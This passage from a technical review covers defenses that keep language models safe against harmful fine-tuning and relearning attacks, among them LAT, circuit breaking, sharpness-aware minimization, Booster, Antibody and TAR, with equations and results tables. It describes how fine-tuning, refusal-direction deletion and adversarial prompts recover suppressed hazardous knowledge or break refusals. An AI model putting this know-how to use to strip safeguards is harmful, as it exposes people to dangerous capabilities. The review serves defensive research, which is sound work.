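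O'Brien and colleagues got an even clearer result when they fine-tuned the models on harmless text, using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their hazardous knowledge, whether or not they also had LAT, while the filtered models did not change. The Wikipedia articles are unlikely to have taught the models this material, so the knowledge had probably remained in the weights. Circuit breaking and LAT had blocked the models from using it, and unrelated training removed the block.

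A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, whereas circuit breaking made models fail on biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Using both defenses improved resistance to several attacks, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. Also, 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data may limit an attacker more than computing power does, given that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

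The comparison is also weak evidence about refusals, because these models had no refusal training and the tests measured only their knowledge. Filtering may not help much with refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, does measure harmful compliance after fine-tuning, and it includes both LAT and circuit breaking.

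### What LAT changes inside the model

Even if LAT does not remove dangerous knowledge, it might make refusals more robust by spreading them across more of the model, so an attacker who disabled one part would leave others working. Two studies from 2025 are relevant to this idea.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, first measured how easily changes to hidden states break refusals. They added random noise to one layer at a time while a model answered 100 harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the noise produced an unsafe answer to 41% of the requests at the most vulnerable layer, and to 96% at one layer or another. They describe such shifts as small, but their method rescales the noise to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the hidden state. For a hidden state with $d$ entries,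 this gives

$$\|\delta\|^2 = d(\mu^2 + \sigma^2) = \|h\|^2$$

so the noise is exactly as long as the hidden state itself. The experiment shows that refusals break under large random shifts, not that they are fragile to slight ones.

Their defense, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds this noise at layers where earlier attacks had succeeded and trains the model to still give its original safe answer. Unlike LAT, it does not search for the worst shift. After only 20 training steps, the researchers average the new weights with the original ones to preserve general ability. On held-out attacks, the average success rate around the most vulnerable layer fell from 29% to 9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The most vulnerable layer also changed in all six models that Gu and colleagues trained. In the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, it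 moved from layer 27 to layer 14. Because these tests perturbed hidden states, they do not show whether the patch would survive fine-tuning.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how LAT changes a model's representation of refusal. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with adversarial training on its embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they computed the difference between the two hidden states, then found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49%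 in the embedding-trained model.

They then tried to remove refusal by deleting the model's refusal direction, computed at layer 14 and scaled to length one as $\hat{r}$, from every hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

| Model | Variation in top two directions | Refusal rate after deleting the model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding adversarial training | 49% | 38.1% |
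| Original | 54% | 20.4% |
| Untargeted LAT | 74% | 16.9% |

Less refusal survived in the models that represented it more concentratedly. This is consistent with a distributed signal being harder to remove, but three versions of one model are too few to establish that, and the confidence intervals for the original and LAT models overlap. The direction from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking the other two models, so LAT may have made refusal easier to locate. Abbas and colleagues did not test the targeted version of LAT, which might organize refusal differently.

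Even if a distributed signal resists this kind of deletion, it may not resist fine-tuning. Deleting one direction leaves any others intact, but fine-tuning can alter all of them at once. The attacker doesn't need to know where refusal is represented, because the gradient of the harmful loss changes whatever weights make the harmful answer less likely.

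## Sharpness-aware minimization: keeping the safety loss low around the weights

Vaccine and LAT perturb hidden states, whereas sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues developed SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to make image classifiers more accurate on new images. They argued that a model generalizes better if its loss is low throughout a neighborhood of its weights, not just at one point. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SAM cut one network's error rate from 2.2% to 1.6%. If a safety loss were low throughout such a neighborhood, small changes to the weights would not undo the safe behavior.

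### From the worst case to a single gradient step

SAM minimizes the highest loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ around the weights:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L(w + \delta)$$

As Vaccine does for hidden states, SAM approximates the loss near $w$ by a straight line:

$$L(w + \delta) \approx L(w) + \delta^{\top} \nabla L(w)$$

The estimated worst perturbation therefore points along the gradient:

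$$\delta^* = \rho \, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}$$

Putting $\delta^*$ back into the straight-line approximation gives

$$L(w + \delta^*) \approx L(w) + \rho \, \|\nabla L(w)\|$$

To this order, SAM adds a penalty on the length of the gradient, which measures how steep the loss is, not how curved. Curvature enters when the optimizer differentiates the penalty. The Hessian $H$ records how the gradient changes as the weights change, so with $v = \nabla L / \|\nabla L\|$,

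$$\nabla \|\nabla L(w)\| = Hv$$

and the full gradient of the penalized loss is $\nabla L(w) + \rho Hv$.

A model with billions of weights has far too large a Hessian to store, but SAM never needs it. The gradient at the perturbed point already contains approximately the same sum:

$$\nabla L(w + \rho v) \approx \nabla L(w) + \rho Hv$$

Each SAM update therefore computes one gradient to find $\delta^*$ and another at $w + \delta^*$, then applies the second gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training, as it does for Vaccine.

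The shortcut ignores how $\delta^*$ changes with $w$. The terms it drops scale with $\rho^2 / \|\nabla L\|$, so they matter most when the gradient is small. Foret and colleagues compared updates with and without these terms. The updates pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training and diverged near the end, but training without the terms gave the lower test error.

### What one step can miss

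The gradient gives the steepest direction at the current point, which may not be the direction in which the loss curves most. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$. At $a = 0$, $b = 0.1$, the gradient points entirely along $b$. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM moves to $b = 0.2$, where the loss is 0.02. Moving the same distance along $a$ would raise the loss to 0.505.

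Adding the next term of the expansion shows what SAM does measure:

$$L(w + \delta^*) \approx L(w) + \rho \|\nabla L(w)\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \, v^{\top} H v$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, argue that the gradient term dominates for most of training and that the curvature term becomes comparable only late, once gradients are small. Even then, the curvature term captures curvature only along $v$. At an exact minimum, the worst-case rise in loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. SAM would have to step along the corresponding eigenvector to find this rise, but Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that in practice the step often aligns poorly with that eigenvector.

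Near a minimum, the gradient is also unreliable because training estimates it from a small batch of examples, and the estimate is mostly noise once the true gradient is close to zero. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Rossi, Campelo and Oliveira, 2026) shows that SAM's perturbation then approaches a random direction. This matters for safety training because it may continue until the safety loss is almost zero, as it did in the Llama2-7B experiment in Huang and colleagues' survey.

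Taking more ascent steps improves the search for nearby high-loss weights but doesn't necessarily improve the model. When Foret and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with five ascent steps per update, the estimated sharpness at the end of training was 2.26, compared with 0.17 for one step, but test error was 2.77% in both cases. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation. SAM computes a gradient at the perturbed weights but applies it at the original ones. After several steps along a curved path, that gradient may no longer point from the original weights toward the high-loss region.

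### Relearning as a worst-case change to the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply SAM to unlearning. Their main baseline is negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the text to be forgotten as the rejected answer in a preference comparison that has no preferred answer. They change the objective to

$$\min_w \; \Bigl[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(w + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(w) \Bigr]$$

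The retain loss preserves general ability, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each step finds $\delta^*$ from an example to be forgotten and computes the forget gradient at $w + \delta^*$. It then computes the retain gradient at the unperturbed weights $w$ and updates the model with the weighted sum of the two gradients.

The inner maximization stands in for the attacker, which requires an assumption that Fan and colleagues state explicitly:

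$$L_{\text{relearn}} = -L_{\text{forget}}$$

The assumption is that any change that lowers the attacker's loss raises the defender's by the same amount. How realistic that is depends on the unlearning method. GradDiff, another baseline, uses the negative of the ordinary training loss as its forget loss, so an attacker who trains on the forgotten text fits the assumption almost exactly. NPO also makes that text less likely, but weights the examples differently. RMU's forget loss is computed from hidden states, so it is less directly related to what the attacker minimizes.

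Under this assumption, the attacker's loss is flat wherever the forget loss is flat, because changing a function's sign does not change its steepness. A penalty on $\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}\|$ therefore also shrinks the attacker's initial gradient. Refusal training lacks this symmetry, because a perturbation can raise the safety loss without lowering the harmful loss. SAM's success against relearning is therefore only indirect evidence that it would protect refusals.

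### Four other ways to smooth the forget loss

If SAM helps by making the forget loss smoother, other smoothing methods should help too. Fan and colleagues tested four.

Random smoothing replaces the worst perturbation with Gaussian noise and minimizes the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \bigl[ L_{\text{forget}}(w + \delta) \bigr] \approx L_{\text{forget}}(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

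The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so this method penalizes curvature averaged over all directions. Fan and colleagues estimated the average from three noise samples.

The gradient penalty minimizes $L_{\text{forget}}(w) + \rho\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(w)\|$, which is SAM's own first-order approximation. The curvature penalty instead measures how much the gradient changes over a short distance $\mu$ along $v$:

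$$L_{\text{forget}}(w) + \gamma \, \bigl\| \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(w + \mu v) - \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(w) \bigr\|$$

For small $\mu$, the penalty is approximately $\gamma\mu\|Hv\|$. Weight averaging takes the average of the weights from several points late in training, without changing the loss. In these experiments, it began at step 100 of 125 and added another set of weights every five steps.

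### Results on hazardous biology

Fan and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a few of the forgotten examples and averaged the results over five random draws. They define unlearning effectiveness as one minus accuracy on the four-option WMDP biology questions, so higher is better and guessing would give 0.75. The original model's 62.5% accuracy in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests corresponds to 0.375. The attacks in the table made one pass over the data unless otherwise noted.

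| Method | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| NPO + random smoothing | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
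| NPO + weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

All the models started at almost the same level, so the later differences reflect resistance to relearning. This evidence is cleaner than the LAT results, where the defended models started with less accessible knowledge. SAM gave the best result in every attack, tying with random smoothing at 40 examples. But it mostly delayed the failure. After 60 examples, plain NPO was back at the original model's level, and NPO with SAM had lost about four fifths of its suppression.

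Both the variety of the attacker's data and the amount of training mattered. NPO with SAM kept an effectiveness of 0.59 after three passes over 20 examples but only 0.45 after one pass over 60, although both runs used 60 examples in total, counting repeats. SAM also helped when the relearning data came from news articles, school mathematics or film reviews instead of biology.

The gradient penalty did worse than SAM even though it is SAM's first-order approximation. The gap may come from the higher-order terms that the penalty leaves out, but the two methods also penalized sharpness at different strengths, since the search covered penalty weights from 1 to 10 and SAM radii from 0.001 to 0.1.

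SAM also improved the other unlearning methods, raising their effectiveness after relearning on 20 examples from 0.45 to 0.65 for GradDiff and from 0.39 to 0.42 for RMU. Counting NPO's rise from 0.57 to 0.70, the methods that better fit the assumption about the attacker's loss gained more. Fan and colleagues instead attribute RMU's small gain to the fact that it changes only layers 5 to 7, whereas the attacker can change every layer. RMU was more resistant when SAM perturbed layers 1 to 7 than when it perturbed only layers 5 to 7.

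Adding SAM to NPO lowered its MMLU score by two points. Using NPO instead of RMU lowered the score much more, since the RMU model scored 0.57 with or without SAM. A developer who chose NPO with SAM over RMU would get a more durable but much less capable model. Other researchers have since retested NPO with SAM alongside other defenses.

### The radius, adversarial prompts and other tasks

Fan and colleagues chose $\rho = 0.01$ for their main experiments. They tested other values on MUSE Books, a benchmark in which a model has to forget text from the Harry Potter novels. Every model in the table scored zero on both kinds of recall before relearning. Lower recall and higher retained knowledge are better.

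| Method | Retained knowledge | Verbatim recall after relearning | Factual recall after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| NPO + SAM, $\rho = 0.001$ | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| NPO + SAM, $\rho = 0.01$ | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| NPO + SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

The smallest radius had little effect. At the largest, the model still forgot completely by these measures, although Fan and colleagues say that this radius disrupted forgetting. It also retained about a third less of the knowledge it was supposed to keep than it did at $\rho = 0.01$. Even at the best setting, the improvement was modest, and more than half of the verbatim recall returned.

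SAM also protected against adversarial prompts, which don't change the weights. An enhanced version of GCG found prefixes that recovered much of the knowledge suppressed by plain NPO, but they didn't make NPO with SAM or with random smoothing any less effective. Under attack, plain NPO's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer stayed close to the original model's, while the smoothed models' predictions differed from the start. A prompt that relies on getting a model past its first few tokens would therefore be less effective against the smoothed models.

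In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to models that describe images, to stop them from mentioning objects that are not there. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a standard unlearning method called EFUF reduced the share of captions that mentioned such objects from 49.4% to 41.8%, but relearning on 140 samples brought it back to 48.9%. With SAM, the share was 34.4% before relearning and 34.6% after. SAM was less effective at preventing relearning in mPLUG-Owl-7B, where the share rose from 37.3% to 45.8%, though it rose more with EFUF, from 43.6% to 59.1%. These results suggest that the benefit is not specific to NPO or to text, but that its size varies a good deal between models.

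### Worst-case or random noise

SAM trains a model against one damaging direction at each step, while random smoothing covers many directions that mostly do less damage. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared the two as ways to build networks for analog chips, whose physical imperfections add random errors to the weights. They trained image classifiers with SAM or random weight noise, then measured accuracy after adding noise of strength $\sigma$, scaled to the size of the weights. The table gives the best setting of each method on CIFAR-100.

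| Test noise $\sigma$ | Ordinary training | SAM | Random-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 53.6% | 61.4% |

SAM protected better than random-noise training against small noise but worse against large noise. Simulations of two real memory devices showed the same pattern, with SAM doing better on the device with small errors and worse on the one with errors about ten times larger.

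Increasing SAM's radius did not close the gap. At $\rho = 0.8$, the classifier's accuracy without noise was 72.3%, compared with 79.3% after ordinary training. Jacobson and colleagues traced this to vanishing gradients. Large worst-case perturbations quickly push the weights into a flat region where the loss is still high but the gradients are too small for training to make progress. Starting with no perturbation and gradually increasing it let SAM use a final radius of 1.0 instead of 0.3, which raised its accuracy under the strongest noise to 60.2%. The same change raised the accuracy of random-noise training to 65.3%.

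These results show that a larger radius can fail because the model trains badly, even if tolerance to larger changes would be useful. They do not mean that random noise is the better defense against fine-tuning. An attacker moves the weights in a chosen direction, and under that kind of change SAM did at least as well as random smoothing in all of Fan and colleagues' biology tests.

### Tolerance beyond the training radius

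The SAM objective does not measure the loss outside the ball. If the curvature stayed constant around a minimum, the worst-case rise in loss would grow with the square of the distance, so a weight change ten times as long as $\rho$ could raise the loss a hundred times as much as a change of length $\rho$.

Experiments with random noise give some idea of how tolerance fades as the noise exceeds the training level. When Jacobson and colleagues tested a classifier trained with noise of 0.02 at a noise level of 0.05, it scored 67.1%, compared with 56.2% for ordinary training and 70.4% for training at 0.05. It therefore kept about three quarters of the benefit of matched training. At 0.07, it scored 50.1%, compared with 47.1% for ordinary training and 59.4% for matched training. That gain is only a quarter of the matched benefit and is within the variation between noise samples. In general, the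 best results came from training with more noise than the test would apply. A developer can do this when the hardware sets the noise level, but can't be sure of doing it when an attacker chooses how much to change the weights.

Fine-tuning probably leaves SAM's ball almost at once. A radius of 0.01 spread evenly over 7 billion weights allows each one to change by about $10^{-7}$. The first step of Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate. At $10^{-5}$, the top of the range that Fan and colleagues searched for unlearning, this adds up to a distance of

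$$10^{-5} \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.8$$

or about 80 times $\rho$. Not all of this movement is in a harmful direction, and LoRA or a gradual start to training would change the figure. Still, when a model resists relearning for many steps, the low loss inside the ball cannot be the whole explanation.

Later work by some of the same researchers also suggests that something besides a small, flat ball is involved. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, studied unlearning with zeroth-order optimizers, which estimate the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly perturbed weights:

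$$\hat{\nabla} L(w) = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(w + \mu u_i) - L(w - \mu u_i)}{2\mu} \, u_i$$

Here each $u_i$ is a random direction, $q$ is the number of directions and $\mu$ is the size of the perturbation. On average, this estimate follows the gradient of a randomly smoothed loss. Compared with models unlearned using Adam, models unlearned this way forgot less at first and lost more general ability, but they resisted relearning better. A hybrid that alternated between Adam and zeroth-order steps removed most of the initial weakness and resisted relearning better than SAM on both WMDP biology and MUSE Books.

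Smoothing alone does not account for this, because zeroth-order training also beat gradient training on a randomly smoothed loss. To test whether the methods had reached different solutions, Lang and colleagues moved in a straight line between the weights of pairs of unlearned models. The amount forgotten stayed stable between Adam and variants of it that use only the sign of each gradient entry, but not between Adam and the zeroth-order optimizer, which suggests that those two had reached separate regions of weight space.

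## Booster, Antibody and TAR: simulating the attacker's weight update

SAM limits how far the safety loss can rise when the weights move a short distance. But an attacker tries to lower a different loss, the one on harmful examples. Booster, Antibody and TAR train against this directly by simulating the attacker's weight update. Unlike Vaccine, they need examples of the material an attacker would train on.

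### One Booster update

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, treat a single training step on harmful data as the basic unit of an attack. Let $u = \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w) / \|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)\|$ be the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest. Booster minimizes

$$L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \lambda \bigl[ L_{\text{harm}}(w) - L_{\text{harm}}(w - \rho u) \bigr]$$

The bracket is the attacker's gain from one step of length $\rho$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that gain counts.

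Each update starts with the safety gradient on a batch of refusals and the harmful gradient on a batch of harmful answers. Booster then moves the weights temporarily by $\rho$ down the harmful gradient and computes the harmful gradient again on the same batch. Finally, it returns to the original weights and updates them using

$$\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \lambda \bigl[ \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w) - \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w - \rho u) \bigr]$$

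Like SAM's update, this formula ignores the fact that the perturbation itself changes with $w$.

Expanding the harmful loss around $w$ shows what the bracket measures:

$$L_{\text{harm}}(w) - L_{\text{harm}}(w - \rho u) \approx \rho \|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \, u^{\top} H_{\text{harm}} u$$

To first order, Booster penalizes the slope of the harmful loss. Its curvature term has the opposite sign from SAM's, because the attacker's step reduces the loss by less when the loss levels off along the way. A "flat" harmful loss here means one with a gentle slope, not necessarily low curvature.

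A model with one weight illustrates how the update works and what it does not determine. With $w = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, we can compare two possible harmful losses, one with a local maximum at $w = 0$ and one with a local minimum there.

| Quantity | Hill: $L_{\text{harm}} = 4 - w^2$ | Valley: $L_{\text{harm}} = w^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful loss at $w = 0.5$ | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Harmful gradient | −1.0 | 1.0 |
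| Weight after the simulated step | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Attacker's gain | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Harmful gradient after the step | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| First gradient minus second | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda = 5$, the correction is 1.0 in both cases. If the safety gradient and the learning rate are both 0.1, the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.39. On the hill, the harmful loss rises to 3.85 and the attacker's next gain falls to 0.09. In the valley, the gain also falls, to 0.07, but only because the harmful loss has dropped to 0.15 and the model already complies.

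The penalty does not separate a high loss on harmful data from a low one, since the slope can be zero at both. The defender wants this harmful loss to be high and flat, and only the safety loss keeps the model away from regions where the harmful loss is low.

During safety training on Llama2-7B, Booster raised the harmful loss only from 1.58 to 1.74, while ordinary training raised it to 3.92. Both safety losses ended at about 0.02 or less. Harmful losses this small must be averages per token, so at 1.74 a harmful answer of 100 tokens would still have a total loss of 174 and a negligible probability. Under attack, the ordinary model's harmful loss fell steeply and was well below Booster's after 2,000 steps. Booster's started lower but fell more slowly, which is what its penalty encourages. Huang and colleagues call the low starting point "a strange phenomenon" and conjecture that smoothing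 the harmful loss changes how safety training affects it.

### When a flat harmful loss is also a flat safety loss

Booster and SAM coincide in one special case. Suppose that near the current weights the harmful loss is a constant minus the safety loss:

$$L_{\text{harm}}(w) = C - L_{\text{safe}}(w)$$

Going down the harmful gradient is then the same as going up the safety gradient, so Booster's simulated attack lands on SAM's perturbed point, $w + \delta^*$. The attacker's gain equals the rise in the safety loss, and Booster's objective becomes

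$$(1 - \lambda) L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}(w + \delta^*)$$

At $\lambda = 1$, this is SAM. Other values of $\lambda$ give the more general penalty on gradient length that *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) introduced to improve accuracy on new data. *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?* (2024) gives the corresponding mixture of two gradients. Fan and colleagues assumed this relation between the two losses when they applied SAM to unlearning.

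Refusal training does not satisfy the assumption, even in a very simple model. Suppose a model can only refuse, with probability $p$, or give one harmful answer. Let $z = \log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$ be the log-odds of refusing. The two losses are $L_{\text{safe}} = \log(1 + e^{-z})$ and $L_{\text{harm}} = \log(1 + e^{z})$, with gradients

$$\nabla L_{\text{safe}} = -(1 - p)\,\nabla z, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{harm}} = p\,\nabla z$$

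The gradients of the safety loss and the harmful loss point in opposite directions, so SAM and Booster test the same weight change. But the gradients have the same length only when $p = 0.5$. If $z$ is the model's only weight and equals 5, the model refuses 99.3% of the time. Moving $z$ to 4.9 raises the safety loss by 0.0007 and lowers the harmful loss by 0.099, about 140 times as much. The safety loss is very flat here by SAM's measure, yet 50 such steps bring $z$ to zero, where the model complies half the time.

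SAM's penalty here is about $\rho(1-p)\|\nabla z\|$, which training can shrink just by making the model more confident in its refusals. Booster's penalty is about $\rho p \|\nabla z\|$, which more confidence does not reduce. To lower it without giving up refusals, training has to make the log-odds less sensitive to the weights. This is closer to what a defender needs, although it only reduces sensitivity near the released weights.

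Real models have more than two possible answers, so the two gradients can also differ in direction. SAM responds to a weight change that turns refusals into gibberish, because this raises the safety loss even though it doesn't help the attacker. Booster responds to a change that makes a harmful answer a thousand times more likely, which can happen while the answer is still too rare to affect the probability of refusing.

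### Booster's original results

Booster appeared in September 2024, and its tests are now mainly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, with $\lambda = 5$ and $\rho = 0.1$. They then fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples of the sentiment task, mixed with different shares of harmful data. The table gives the harmful scores.

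| Harmful share of data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

All three models started out about equally safe. Booster did not reduce accuracy on the sentiment task, and when 10% of the examples were harmful, it cut Gemma2-9B's harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2. But its protection weakened as the attack grew. When the customer uploaded 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, Booster's score was 50.9, compared with 75.3 for ordinary alignment. Booster also did little when the customer's task was following general instructions, scoring 36.7 compared with 40.7 for ordinary alignment.

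Booster was sensitive to its settings. With $\rho = 0.1$, values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 20 kept the harmful score below 9, but at $\lambda = 100$ it was 77.2. Raising $\rho$ to 0.5 with $\lambda = 5$ gave a score of 72.4. The best settings also varied with the customer's task, which a developer cannot know in advance.

These tests also cast some doubt on the slope explanation. To first order, the penalty depends only on the product $\lambda\rho$. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the product was 0.05 and the harmful score was 4.7. With $\rho = 0.1$, products of 0.01 and 0.1 gave scores of 25.6 and 26.0, hardly better than the 27.0 with no penalty. If only the product mattered, 0.05 should not have worked so much better than both a smaller and a larger value. Perhaps a step of 0.1 is too long for a straight-line approximation of the harmful loss, in which case Booster's usual setting does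 more than penalize the local slope.

Simulating the attack with 50 harmful examples was enough to bring the score to 5.1. With only 20, the score was 54.0, which is worse than using no defense.

A developer can also use Booster and Vaccine together, as Akram and colleagues do. Huang and colleagues tested this combination with only 500 safety examples. Averaged over five customer dataset sizes, the harmful score was 41.2 for the combination, 45.1 for Booster alone and 62.1 for Vaccine alone, so most of the protection came from Booster. Booster alone raised safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours because each update computes three gradients instead of one.

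### Antibody: an adaptive penalty, and help during fine-tuning

*Antibody* starts from flatness explicitly. It defines the sharpness of the harmful loss as the most an attacker could gain within a ball:

$$S(w) = L_{\text{harm}}(w) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(w + \delta)$$

Booster adds its penalty to the safety loss and lets training trade one against the other. Antibody instead poses a constrained problem:

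$$\min_w L_{\text{safe}}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} S(w')$$

Among the weights where the harmful loss is flattest, it looks for those with the lowest safety loss.

Training approaches this one step at a time. Let $g = \nabla L_{\text{safe}}$ and $s = \nabla S$. The method looks for the update direction $d$ that is closest to $g$ while still reducing the sharpness at a required rate $a$:

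$$\min_d \tfrac{1}{2}\|d - g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s^{\top} d \ge a$$

The solution is $d = g + \lambda_t s$. With the required rate set to $a = \xi\|s\|^2$, where $\xi$ is a constant, the weight is

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0, \; \xi - \frac{s^{\top} g}{\|s\|^2}\right)$$

The extra weight $\lambda_t$ shrinks, possibly to zero, when the safety update already makes the harmful loss flatter ($s^{\top} g > 0$), and grows when the two goals conflict. Antibody estimates the minimum inside $S$ with one normalized gradient step, so holding $\lambda_t$ constant gives Booster. The experiments used $\xi = 5$, which makes $\lambda_t$ equal to Booster's default of 5 when the two gradients are perpendicular.

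Antibody adds a second term to safety training, the loss on generic refusals at the attacked weights $w - \rho u$. As in SAM, this term is a safety loss at perturbed weights, but the perturbation follows the harmful gradient. In the two-answer model above, the perturbed point would be exactly the one SAM uses. Antibody therefore trains for both kinds of flatness.

The remaining component works only during the customer's fine-tuning. For each example in a batch of size $B$, with prompt $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, the company compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a generic refusal $y_r$:

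$$r_i = \log \frac{p_w(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_w(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weight $\omega_i$ multiplies the gradient of example $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A model that still refuses harmful requests gives harmful examples a low score, so it learns little from them. The defense relies on the safety training surviving long enough for the model to identify the harmful examples. Like other defenses that act during fine-tuning, it is also unavailable for open-weight models.

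An ablation separates these contributions by adding one component in each row of the table. The attack fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 GSM8K examples, 20% of them harmful.

| Component added | When it acts | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary alignment) | | 23.9 | 10.9% |
| Flat harmful loss, adaptive weight | Safety training | 13.0 | 16.0% |
| Down-weighting of suspect examples | Customer's fine-tuning | 4.4 | 13.8% |
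| Refusal loss at the attacked weights | Safety training | 1.2 | 15.1% |

Flattening the harmful loss during safety training accounts for about half of the total reduction. The refusal term in the last row also changes only safety training, but its main purpose is to keep the down-weighting accurate as the model drifts. Its effect was inconsistent without down-weighting. When added to Booster, it lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3 when the customer uploaded 1,000 examples, but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500. A developer who releases the weights should not expect a score near 1.2.

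It is also unclear how much the adaptive weight improves on Booster. On news topic classification, making Booster's weight adaptive cut the harmful score from 15.9 to 9.0. But on GSM8K, Antibody's flatness term alone scored 13.0, worse than the 9.1 for Booster with its constant weight. These comparisons used separate harmful data for safety training, attack and evaluation, because the datasets in earlier work, including Booster's, overlapped. Booster's original scores may therefore have been somewhat too favorable.

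Gradient measurements give more direct evidence that the penalty flattens the harmful loss at the start of an attack. Before any customer fine-tuning, harmful examples produced smaller gradients than harmless ones in a model aligned with Antibody. After ordinary alignment, the harmful gradients were comparatively large. *Antibody* adds the down-weighting because small gradients can still add up over many steps. Even the full method began to fail at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

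### TAR: simulating whole fine-tuning runs

One simulated step covers only the start of an attack. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates runs of 64 steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) introduced it in August 2024, a month before Booster came out.

Let $A(w)$ be the weights after a simulated attack $A$. TAR minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \; \mathbb{E}_{A} \bigl[ L_{\text{TR}}(A(w)) \bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

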